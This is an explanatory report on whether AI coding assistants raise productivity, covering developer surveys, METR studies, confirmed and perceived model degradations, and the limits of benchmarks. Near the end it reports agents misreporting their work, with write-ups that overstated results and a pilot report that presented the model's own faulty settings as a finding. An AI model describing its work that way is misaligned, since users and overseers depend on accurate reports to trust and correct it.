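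The share of engineers who named the maintainability of AI-written code as their main concern also rose, from 3% in October to 19% by April. It was the only concern whose ranking changed significantly. This matches the lasting rise in complexity in the Cursor projects over roughly the same period. One would also expect it if the problems with hard-to-follow code become visible only when someone has to change it.

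The study excluded people who had already given up on AI, so Vella and Blincoe say that their figure means "84% of continuing users". They also didn't ask how long participants had been using AI. Some may have become disappointed and adjusted their expectations long before October 2024, in which case the study would have missed that change.

Others may have become disappointed and ignored the second questionnaire. If all 63 people who did not answer it had stopped seeing any benefit, only about half of the original group would still have reported one. That assumption is very pessimistic, because people have many reasons not to respond. Only four of the people who completed the second questionnaire said they weren't using AI, and they may never have started, since the invitation also went to engineers who had not used AI in October.

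Between the two questionnaires, 82% of the engineers also changed the combination of assistants they used, and the average number per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. Better tools may have kept the ratings up while people's standards rose, or the ratings may never have been very sensitive to the tools. In the Cursor projects, output returned to its previous level within months, and in METR's first trial, developers reported a gain even though AI had slowed them down. The steady 84% is therefore good evidence that these engineers remained satisfied with their productivity, but much weaker evidence that AI kept raising it.

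### Four years of Stack Overflow surveys

The best-known figures on developers' opinions seem to show a clear fall and the beginning of a recovery. In Stack Overflow's *developer survey 2023* (2023), 77% of respondents were favourable towards using AI tools in their work. The share fell to 72% in the *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), which suggested disappointing results as a possible reason, and to 60% in the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025). It rose to 62% in 2026.

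The largest part of this fall coincides with an apparent change in who answered the question, so it may not be the downward slope of a hype cycle. In 2024, 70% of the survey's respondents gave an opinion of AI, about what one would expect if Stack Overflow asked only the 76% who used AI or planned to. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about using AI also gave an opinion of it, including the 16% who didn't use AI and had no plans to.

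If none of the 16% with no plans to use AI were favourable, then 71% of the other respondents were, almost the same as the previous year's 72%. If a tenth of that 16% were favourable, the figure for the other respondents would be 69%. Most of the overall fall from 72% to 60% could therefore come from including people who had rejected AI.

The same change could explain much of the rise in unfavourable answers, from 6% to 20%. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports cooler opinions among people learning to code, attributes them to novelty "giving way to pragmatic evaluation", and describes a similar trend among respondents as a whole. That may have happened too, and the most common complaint in 2025, made by 66% of respondents, was about answers that were almost right. But the published percentages could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

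The small recovery in 2026 is also hard to interpret. When Stack Overflow asked about trust that year, only 0.5% of respondents chose the answer for people who were unsure or didn't use AI. Either the survey again included few non-users, or many of them chose an answer that expressed distrust. If it included few, the 62% describes mainly users, whose opinion may have kept falling since 2025. "Very favorable" also rose from 23% to 32%, but the next option down had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which might have led moderately satisfied people to choose "very favorable".

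The respondents also differ from year to year. They choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). About 90,000 people took part in 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023), but 30,903 did in 2026. Many developers now ask an AI the simple questions they used to look up on Stack Overflow. If keen AI users visit the site less, they are less likely to see the survey, and the respondents will seem less enthusiastic about AI than developers in general.

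At the same time, the share of respondents using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. As with the hype cycle, the average opinion could fall because more cautious people started using AI, without anyone becoming disappointed.

The reported rise in trust, from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, is even less informative because the question changed. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026 it asked them to choose the circumstances in which they trusted AI, and nearly half chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A cautious developer who checks everything could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and this answer in 2026 without changing their mind.

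Stack Overflow's 87% figure for 2026 counts everyone who trusted AI in any circumstances. Only 23% trusted it for many tasks, which is lower than the share who trusted it in 2025. So whether trust rose sharply or fell depends on which 2026 answers count as trust.

Even the starting figure of 31% seems to be wrong. The 2025 survey found that 33% trusted AI output and 46% distrusted it. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) does include the number 31%, but as the share who *distrusted* AI in 2024, so somebody may have copied the wrong figure.

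### Faster work and more valuable work

People also give different answers when asked how much faster AI makes them and how much more they accomplish with it. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

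The two can differ because people spend some of the time they save on extra work, like the custom dashboards described earlier. Suppose an engineer's main work used to fill a 40-hour week. With AI it takes 30 hours, and the engineer uses the other 10 for extras, such as tidier reports and charts, which would have taken 60 hours by hand. The week's work would now take 100 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully report being 2.5 times as fast. But if the extras together are worth a fifth as much as the main work, the week's work is worth only 1.2 times as much as before.

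Value can also rise by more than speed suggests, if AI lets people do an important project that nobody could have done before. METR expected the opposite, value rising by less than speed, to be more common, and the answers fit that expectation. Value therefore matters more to someone deciding how many engineers to hire. It is also harder to estimate than speed, because people have to imagine a month in which they would have chosen different work.

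Respondents had trouble estimating how much AI increased the value of their work. METR asked how long they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without it in the same time. The answers should match, since someone who would have needed two months to do one month's work would have delivered about half the value in one month. But the answers differed noticeably, which suggests that a reported gain of 1.4 or 2 times is a rough impression.

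METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave a figure of ten times or more in at least two answers. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information about another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed greater speed or quantity rather than value.

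The lowest estimates of value came from METR's own staff. METR offers four possible reasons:

- They know about the perception gap in its earlier trial, and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about that gap, and have corrected too much.
- Their work differs from that of the other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI would help a lot.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, learning about the perception gap can make people better judges of their own productivity. But the trial measured the tools of early 2025, and METR's staff could be giving its result too much weight and underrating the tools of 2026, which would be the opposite of the mistake the developers in the trial made. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because METR didn't measure anyone's actual gain.

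The medians also don't represent technical workers in general. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer a long questionnaire. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average, which probably brought in some people without strong feelings.

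The median respondent to METR's survey thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. Respondents remembered early 2025 as a time when AI already helped them, not as a disappointing period before the tools became good. But they gave all three figures on the same day, so the steady rise may reflect how they think AI has progressed more than how they felt at the time. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would allow their forecasts for 2027 to be compared with what they report then.

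## When users say that a tool has become worse

Many disappointed users think their assistant was good at launch and that the provider has made it worse since. That is possible, because a name like Claude Code covers a model, the software that gives the model its files and instructions, and the servers that run it. The provider can change any of these without changing the name. But the service may also be unchanged, and its users may have moved on to harder tasks or started to notice faults they used to miss.

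### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Within a few months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that it had got worse, and some believed OpenAI had weakened it to save money. OpenAI denied this and suggested, as Futurism reported at the time, that people who used the model more heavily were noticing problems they hadn't seen before. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that "the novelty has worn off", though he criticised OpenAI for changing its models without release notes.

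*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models, both still available, on the same questions. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the study as proof that the complaints were right.

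The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that the programming test had not checked whether the code was correct. It used 50 easy exercises and sent each whole reply to an automatic judge, which rejected the June replies largely because GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the share of correct solutions rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, though with only 50 exercises, chance could explain part of that rise. The new formatting still broke software that ran the replies directly, but people who copied the code out by hand had no reason to complain.

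The test on prime numbers was also flawed, because at first every number in it was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". They concluded that neither version could tell whether a number was prime.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes of their own, and the March version still scored 84%. The two results are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, while about two-thirds of the non-primes in the range that Chen and colleagues used are even or end in 5. A model that called those non-prime and everything else prime would get all the primes and two-thirds of the non-primes right, which also comes to about 84%. So the March version may have used little more than this simple rule. The June version didn't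 apply even that rule and called nearly every number non-prime, usually in one word, although the prompt told it to reason step by step.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore saw a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost ability. They accepted that this is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working. When Chen and colleagues asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it had begun to capitalise the answer. A program searching for the lower-case word would find nothing, even though a person would hardly notice the change. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, however, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often put its answers in a form that the search software couldn't read.

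James Zou, one of the three researchers, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 had become better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The study showed that users were right that GPT-4 had changed. It didn't support the theory about saving money, and it didn't test whether the people complaining were getting worse results on their own work.

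### Faults that Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic has twice investigated complaints about Claude and found real faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) attributed the first faults to the servers, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) attributed the second to changes to the software around the model.

| What went wrong | When | Share of use affected |
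|---|---|---|
| Servers set up for very long inputs received ordinary requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025, on some platforms longer | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting put stray foreign characters or obvious errors into answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not published |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Late August to 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |
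| Claude Code thought less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Not published, but most users kept the default |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions resumed after more than an hour idle, number not published |
| An instruction to write briefly made the code worse | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not published |

The percentages for 2025 understate how bad the misdirected requests were for the users they affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers, and after that their next messages were likely to go there too, so one programmer could have trouble all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing unusual.

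Anthropic's tests were badly suited to finding this. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a benchmark's average score falls by less than one point, even if all of those requests fail. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final results looked normal. Anthropic admitted that it relied too heavily on noisy tests, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

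Each of the faults in 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic chose the lower thinking level deliberately, because its tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waiting times. It says it never intentionally degrades its models, and the model was the same, but users who kept the default got less thinking from it. The deletion of reasoning was an accident. It happened only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. The instruction to write briefly passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only later, when it removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

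Some users had better evidence than an impression. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". The executive had analysed logs of 6,852 sessions. The blog rentierdigital reports that the median length of Claude's visible reasoning fell from 2,200 characters in January to 600 in March, and that the number of files it read before making a change fell from 6.6 to 2.0. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that one suspected change only hid the reasoning from the screen. Hiding it could affect the character count, but it wouldn't make Claude read fewer files. The logs were a good reason to investigate, but they came from ordinary work, which may also have changed between January and March.

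Willison (2026), who had doubted the complaints about GPT-4, wrote that these later complaints were "grounded in real problems". But complaints don't closely track when faults occur. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) appeared on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed two of the faults and before it introduced the instruction to write briefly. News takes time to travel and some users may not have installed the update, so the complaints could still be true, but their volume on a given day is a poor measure of the service that day.

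### OpenAI's investigations of Codex

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looked into several weeks of complaints and found no single large fault. Neither the staff's own use nor the main product statistics had shown a decline. The team did find smaller problems, including some older hardware that gave slightly worse results and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

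Users had also changed how they worked. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues, and more and more sessions needed this. Tests confirmed that results get worse with each summary. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools, and the team recommended simpler setups. So the two explanations for a decline can overlap. A user who trusts an agent with longer conversations may get worse answers even if the provider has changed nothing.

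The investigation also missed a performance fault in a version of Codex that OpenAI had released on 1 October 2025. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the programmer johnzfitch traced the fault to a new security measure that ran whenever the program started, and reported this with measurements in January 2026. OpenAI had a fix the next day, 100 days after the release. It is unclear how many of the autumn's complaints this fault caused.

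OpenAI has published much less about its later faults. In May 2026 the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, announced fixes for two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, no formal account followed, so outsiders don't know what the issues were, how many people they affected or why tests missed them. In September, Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reported that the Codex team had fixed several defects after complaints about GPT-6 Astra.

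We can't tell from these cases how often complaining users are right, because providers that find no fault usually don't say so. Complaints can also continue after a repair. Editor J quotes a user who in mid-May still thought Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.7, more than three weeks after the company withdrew the harmful instruction. There may have been another fault, or the user may have stopped giving the tool the benefit of the doubt.

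### How to tell a real decline from a perceived one

Rerunning old tasks, the check described earlier, works best if the user prepares while still happy with the tool. This means saving some prompts from real work, along with the answers, the settings, the exact version of the tool, and the code as it was that day. Saving the code matters because, as turnsout notes in a forum discussion, the "same task" a month later may involve a larger and more complicated codebase. The user may also have stopped including a helpful detail in the prompt without realising it.

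When the tool seems to have become worse, the user reruns the saved prompts on the current version, and on the original version if the provider still offers it. If the original version's new answers are worse than its saved ones, the fault is probably in the servers or the surrounding software, since the model is supposed to be the same. If the original version does as well as before and the current one does worse, the update caused the decline. If all the results are about equal, the cause is probably the tasks or the user.

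Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know their dates, since a person who expects a decline will look harder for faults in the recent ones. If the user now gives the saved answers lower marks than they did at the time, they have become stricter.

Each prompt needs several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. Only 2.8% changed between two runs of the March version, and 7.0% between two runs of the June version, so most of the 27% was a real difference between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these repeat runs as the closest published counterpart to its own check of a version against itself. It adds that none of the earlier studies it reviews reports the smallest change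 that the study's method could detect.

The confirmed faults suggest further precautions. The changes to Claude Code in 2026 did not affect the API, the direct connection through which other programs use the model, so a test run through the API would have found nothing wrong. Users therefore have to test the product they work with. Running the same prompts through both the product and the API would show whether the problem lies in the product's own software. Some of the saved tasks should be long sessions with a break in the middle, or the test will miss faults like the deleted reasoning. The dispute over GPT-4 is a reason to score code twice, once exactly as delivered and once without the formatting.

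### What a daily tracker can detect

Few users will do all this, and some rely on public trackers instead. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that runs Claude Code itself on 50 tasks from a coding benchmark every day. With so few tasks, the daily score has to change by about 13.8 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks).

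Such a tracker would have missed some of the confirmed faults. Suppose the instruction to write briefly had lowered the tracker's score by three points. The instruction was in place for four days, or 200 tasks, and over that many tasks only a change of six or seven points would stand out. Even after three weeks, the tracker would have had only about an even chance of detecting the drop. Or suppose the tool normally solves half the tasks, and 16% of all tasks go to the wrong servers and fail. The score would fall by eight points, which is within the normal variation for a single day.

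A tracker also produces false alarms. If it flags every change that would happen by chance less than 5% of the time, it will flag about 18 days a year even if the tool never changes. On about nine of those days the score will be unusually low, so about every six weeks someone could post a chart showing a decline that didn't happen.

The number of actions the agent takes, and how long they take, may reveal a change sooner than the score does. In the AMD logs, the number of files Claude read fell by more than two-thirds, while Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results. But an agent that reads fewer files may have become more efficient, so a change like this is a reason to rerun the saved prompts.

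Providers' status pages mostly record problems other than worse answers. For example, Anthropic's incident notice *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), posted on 27 November, reports a rise in requests that ended in an error but doesn't mention worse answers.

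## Why a high test score need not mean a useful tool

Users couldn't work out from a model's test score how much time the tool would save them, even if a tracker measured that score perfectly. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be marked quickly, whereas at work a colleague has to accept the result, one job may take dozens of steps, and writing code is only part of a developer's week.

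### What the automatic tests check

One of the most quoted scores for coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and requests from 12 open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite their results on it. The agent receives the report and the project's code from before the issue was fixed, then changes the code. If the changed code passes automatic tests, including some that came with the original fix, the issue counts as solved.

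A score of 60% does not necessarily mean that the agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. METR paid four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

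The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%, so their decisions involve some personal taste or chance. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues, but maintainers would merge only 20 of those changes. Its adjusted acceptance rate would be 20/68, or about 29%.

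Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the automatic tests, and 35 points lower without the correction. The 24-point gap had a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Others solved it but broke something else, and others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Some of these faults are much more serious for the user than others. An agent can often tidy up its code after one more instruction, but a wrong fix that has passed its tests may go unnoticed until it causes trouble.

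The maintainers' reviews and the test results also differed on when the models had improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of issues on which the tests passed rose from 51 to 60 out of 95. The number of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because many more of the changes failed on code quality. Between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests passed on only three more issues, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. With 95 issues, chance could explain part of this pattern. But a user could have been right to see little progress in the first upgrade and more in the second, even though the test scores rose more in the first.

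METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks. The result is therefore a poor guide to how many changes a developer could get merged after a round or two of corrections, or to how well the models of late 2026 perform.

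Automatic tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked 27 issues for this problem and found it in only one, or about 4%. But faulty tests matter more as scores rise. If four issues in 100 have a test that rejects good answers, they account for 8% of the failures of an agent that solves half the issues, and 40% of the failures of one that solves 90%. A model's score may therefore level off near the top of a benchmark because the remaining issues have faulty tests, even if the model is still improving.

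### Small errors in long tasks

The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, and a longer job gives an agent many more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, that rises to 82%.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Change in a person's time on a four-hour job |
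|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 13% more |
| 95% | 36% | 11% less |
| 98% | 67% | 42% less |
| 99% | 82% | 57% less |

The last column assumes that a person spends an hour checking the agent's attempt and, if it is wrong, does the whole job by hand. The share of time saved is then the agent's success rate minus the share of the job's time spent checking. Here checking takes a quarter of the time needed to do the job by hand, so the agent saves time only if it succeeds on more than 25% of attempts.

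Going from 95% to 99% per step would look like a minor improvement on a test that marks single steps, but it increases the time saved about fivefold. Someone who gave up on the agent at 90% because it lost them time would have judged it correctly. If they still avoid it at 98%, they miss the large saving that the eight-point improvement made possible.

The calculation assumes that an agent can't recover from a mistake, but real agents often can. If an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes 60% of those mistakes, only 2% of its steps leave a mistake in place, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 67%. Getting better at catching and fixing mistakes can therefore help an agent as much as making fewer of them.

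It also assumes that all steps are equally hard and that their outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that the agent gets 99% of steps right on half of the jobs and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent completes 82% of the first kind of job and 15% of the second, or about 48% overall. That is better than 36%, and better still for a user who can tell in advance which jobs suit the agent. METR's finding that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on some two-hour tasks and always failed on others suggests that real work is closer to this mixed case.

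The same subtraction explains why weak models could already be useful for line completion. Checking a line is so quick that the tool saves time overall even if most of its suggestions are wrong.

This gap may also help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial. The slowdown was surprising partly because the best models at the time solved 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would have accepted only about half of those fixes, the success rate falls to between 20% and 26%, and a developer who needed a quarter of the usual task time to check the AI's work would have saved almost no time. The comparison is rough, because the trial used different tasks and its participants could correct the AI as they went. METR says only that the gap makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

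### The rest of the job

Suppose coding takes up 30% of a programmer's job, and an assistant makes it three times faster. Coding now takes 10% of the original time and the other work still takes 70%, so the whole job takes 80% as long, which makes it 1.25 times faster (1/0.8). Even if coding took no time, the job would be only about 1.43 times faster. This is Brooks's argument about essence and accidents, applied to a programmer's working week.

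The calculation may also explain why users can feel that progress has stalled when it hasn't. If a later model makes coding three times faster again, coding shrinks from 10% of the original time to about 3%. The whole job is now 1.36 times as fast as at the start, but only 9% faster than after the first improvement. The second improvement sped up coding as much as the first, but the programmer notices it much less because little coding time was left to save.

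A tool that starts to help with another part of the job can save more time. If review and testing also take up 30% of the original time, halving them once coding is three times faster cuts the total from 80% to 65% of the original, which makes the whole job 1.54 times faster. So it matters a great deal whether a new model only writes better code or can also take over some of the work around it.

Faster coding can also add to that other work. In a 40-hour week, the first improvement saves eight hours. If the extra code needs four more hours of review and repair, the net saving is four hours.

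The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people in software teams every year about how quickly their teams deliver changes and how often a release causes a failure or needs unplanned repairs. DORA's 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, draws on nearly 5,000 responses. Teams that used AI more tended to deliver software faster, but their releases were less stable. A year earlier, DORA had found that teams using more AI tended to have slightly slower delivery as well as less stable releases.

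One would expect this result if AI sped up writing code more than reviewing and testing it. DORA's researchers describe AI as an amplifier that helps well-organised teams and worsens the problems of badly organised ones. But a survey can't show that AI caused the instability. Teams under pressure to release quickly may adopt AI sooner and have more failures with or without it. The agents have also changed a great deal since the survey.

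### Tests made from real jobs

The Remote Labor Index is designed to be less artificial than most benchmarks because it uses projects that freelancers have already done for pay. It covers 240 projects in 23 fields, many of them outside programming. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, each project comes with its original input files, such as audio or images, and people grade the agent's files by inspecting them, with the freelancer's work as a reference. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

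In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. Scale AI, one of the companies behind the index, calculated that it would have earned $1,720, so its successes were worth less than $300 each on average. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short or folders left empty. Any freelancer would check for an empty folder before handing over the work, but it is hard to tell from a test that asks for a short answer whether an agent would do the same.

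In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Suppose checking the agent's attempt costs a client a quarter of the project's price, and the client hires a freelancer if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first would have added more than a fifth to the client's costs. At 41.3%, it saves about 16%, not counting what the agent costs to run, even though Fable 5.2 still fails on most of the projects.

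Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are smaller but closer to an office job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no help.

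The two best models then met 65% of the requirements on average. In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Neither met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

A model can average 82% and still not finish anything, because a finished piece of work has to meet all its requirements at once. Suppose a report has ten requirements, and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time. If it met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time, and at 95% it would do so 60% of the time. The requirements a model still misses may also be the hardest. Hong and colleagues point out that models could propose promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into experiments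 that someone could run. Even on a graphic, with many examples of Epoch's style to copy, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points apart, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of AI capability. If the November round had about as many tasks as the October one, a gap of about 60 points on three tasks would account for the whole difference. A different choice of tasks could therefore change the ranking.

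Other tests also suggest that an overall score hides differences that matter to programmers. GPT-6 Astra led the index when it came out, but Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it was behind Fable 5.1 on the software part. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx's 206 tasks, which come from 11 fields such as chip design, finance and law, but called it bad at software engineering. A programmer who chose a tool by either overall ranking could easily have picked a weaker one for software work.

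Agents may also be a poor fit for code they have never seen. When Specific Labs tested agents on private company code, even the best one failed on most attempts. This may be partly because a change to that code can affect billing or taxes and has to follow rules that exist nowhere else. Specific Labs ran each of its ten tasks many times, which makes the score on those tasks more precise but doesn't make the tasks more typical.

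Most of these tests measure an agent working alone. Someone who answers the agent's questions and corrects its first draft will often get more out of it than the score suggests. The subtraction used earlier has the same limit. It counts a failed attempt as worthless, but a draft that meets 82% of the requirements may save hours.

### When the agent reports on its own work

An agent usually hands over its work with a summary of what it did. Unless the summary is reliable, the user has to check everything or accept some faulty work. Benchmark scores rarely show whether an agent's summaries are reliable, because most graders look only at the result.

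In October 2026 Epoch AI published a study in which it asked agents to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Owen (2026) concluded in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it cannot yet do so.

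The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. Epoch could correct this because it measured the gains itself, but a manager who commissioned the research and read only the write-up could not have. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both already knew about the human method, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from their own ideas.

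GPT-6 Astra's report on its pilot experiment was similarly misleading, because it presented the model's own faulty settings as a finding. Having the model review its work may not solve the problem either, since models in Epoch's November tests preferred their own output to better work by people.

An agent can become more useful by reporting more of its failures, even if it gets no better at the jobs and its benchmark score stays the same. Suppose an agent succeeds on 82 of 100 jobs and reports success on all of them. A user who trusts the reports accepts 18 faulty results. If the agent instead reported 12 of its 18 failures, the user would accept 88 results, six of them faulty. The share of faulty results among those accepted would fall from 18% to 7%.

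These examples come from research, where the work produced includes a conclusion. Programmers can at least run the code an agent writes, but its claim that it has tested a change thoroughly, or that a slow query no longer matters, can be just as hard to confirm as a research finding.

### Checkable work and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks will become a worse guide to usefulness as models improve, because most benchmarks consist of easily verified tasks.

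AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents handled the engineering, but expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Epoch similarly found that models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis and worst on designing experiments and interpreting the results.

It is less clear that the gap is growing. In one of the few measurements over time, the share of changes that METR's maintainers would merge rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to four points with a standard error of 12. METR calls this weak evidence, and the data end with a model from September 2025.

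Scores on work-based tests have meanwhile risen very quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, although no program can mark a video or a product design. The best average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between two rounds less than a month apart. In February, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI. It failed all of them, and he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. By October, his colleagues were already leaving some of their basic charts to Fable 5.1.

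Both findings can be true, because "open-ended" covers two difficulties. A task may be hard to mark automatically, or nobody may have decided yet what a good result would be. Freelance projects have the first difficulty but much less of the second, since the client has written a brief. Models have improved a great deal on such work, but they are still weak when they have to choose the question themselves, such as which experiment would be informative or which result matters. The studies weren't designed to separate the two difficulties, so this is only the most likely interpretation.

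For programmers, that would mean agents should soon become much more useful for well-described changes, including changes that only a person can judge. They would improve more slowly at deciding what the software should do. People who mostly make well-described changes and people who mostly decide what to build could therefore disagree about whether a new model is better, and both be right.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. A simple calculation supports them, at least for now. If every change at a company waits two days for a colleague's approval, a model that writes the change in ten minutes instead of an hour will hardly affect when customers receive it. The company would gain more from faster approvals, which don't require a better model.

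## How forecasts of AI progress turned out, and how to recognise a jump

People who call a new model a leap or a disappointment are comparing it with what they expected, and most never wrote down their expectations. Some forecasters did, with numbers and dates, so we can check whether they predicted too much progress or too little, and by how much.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the 421 participants' answers.

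| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
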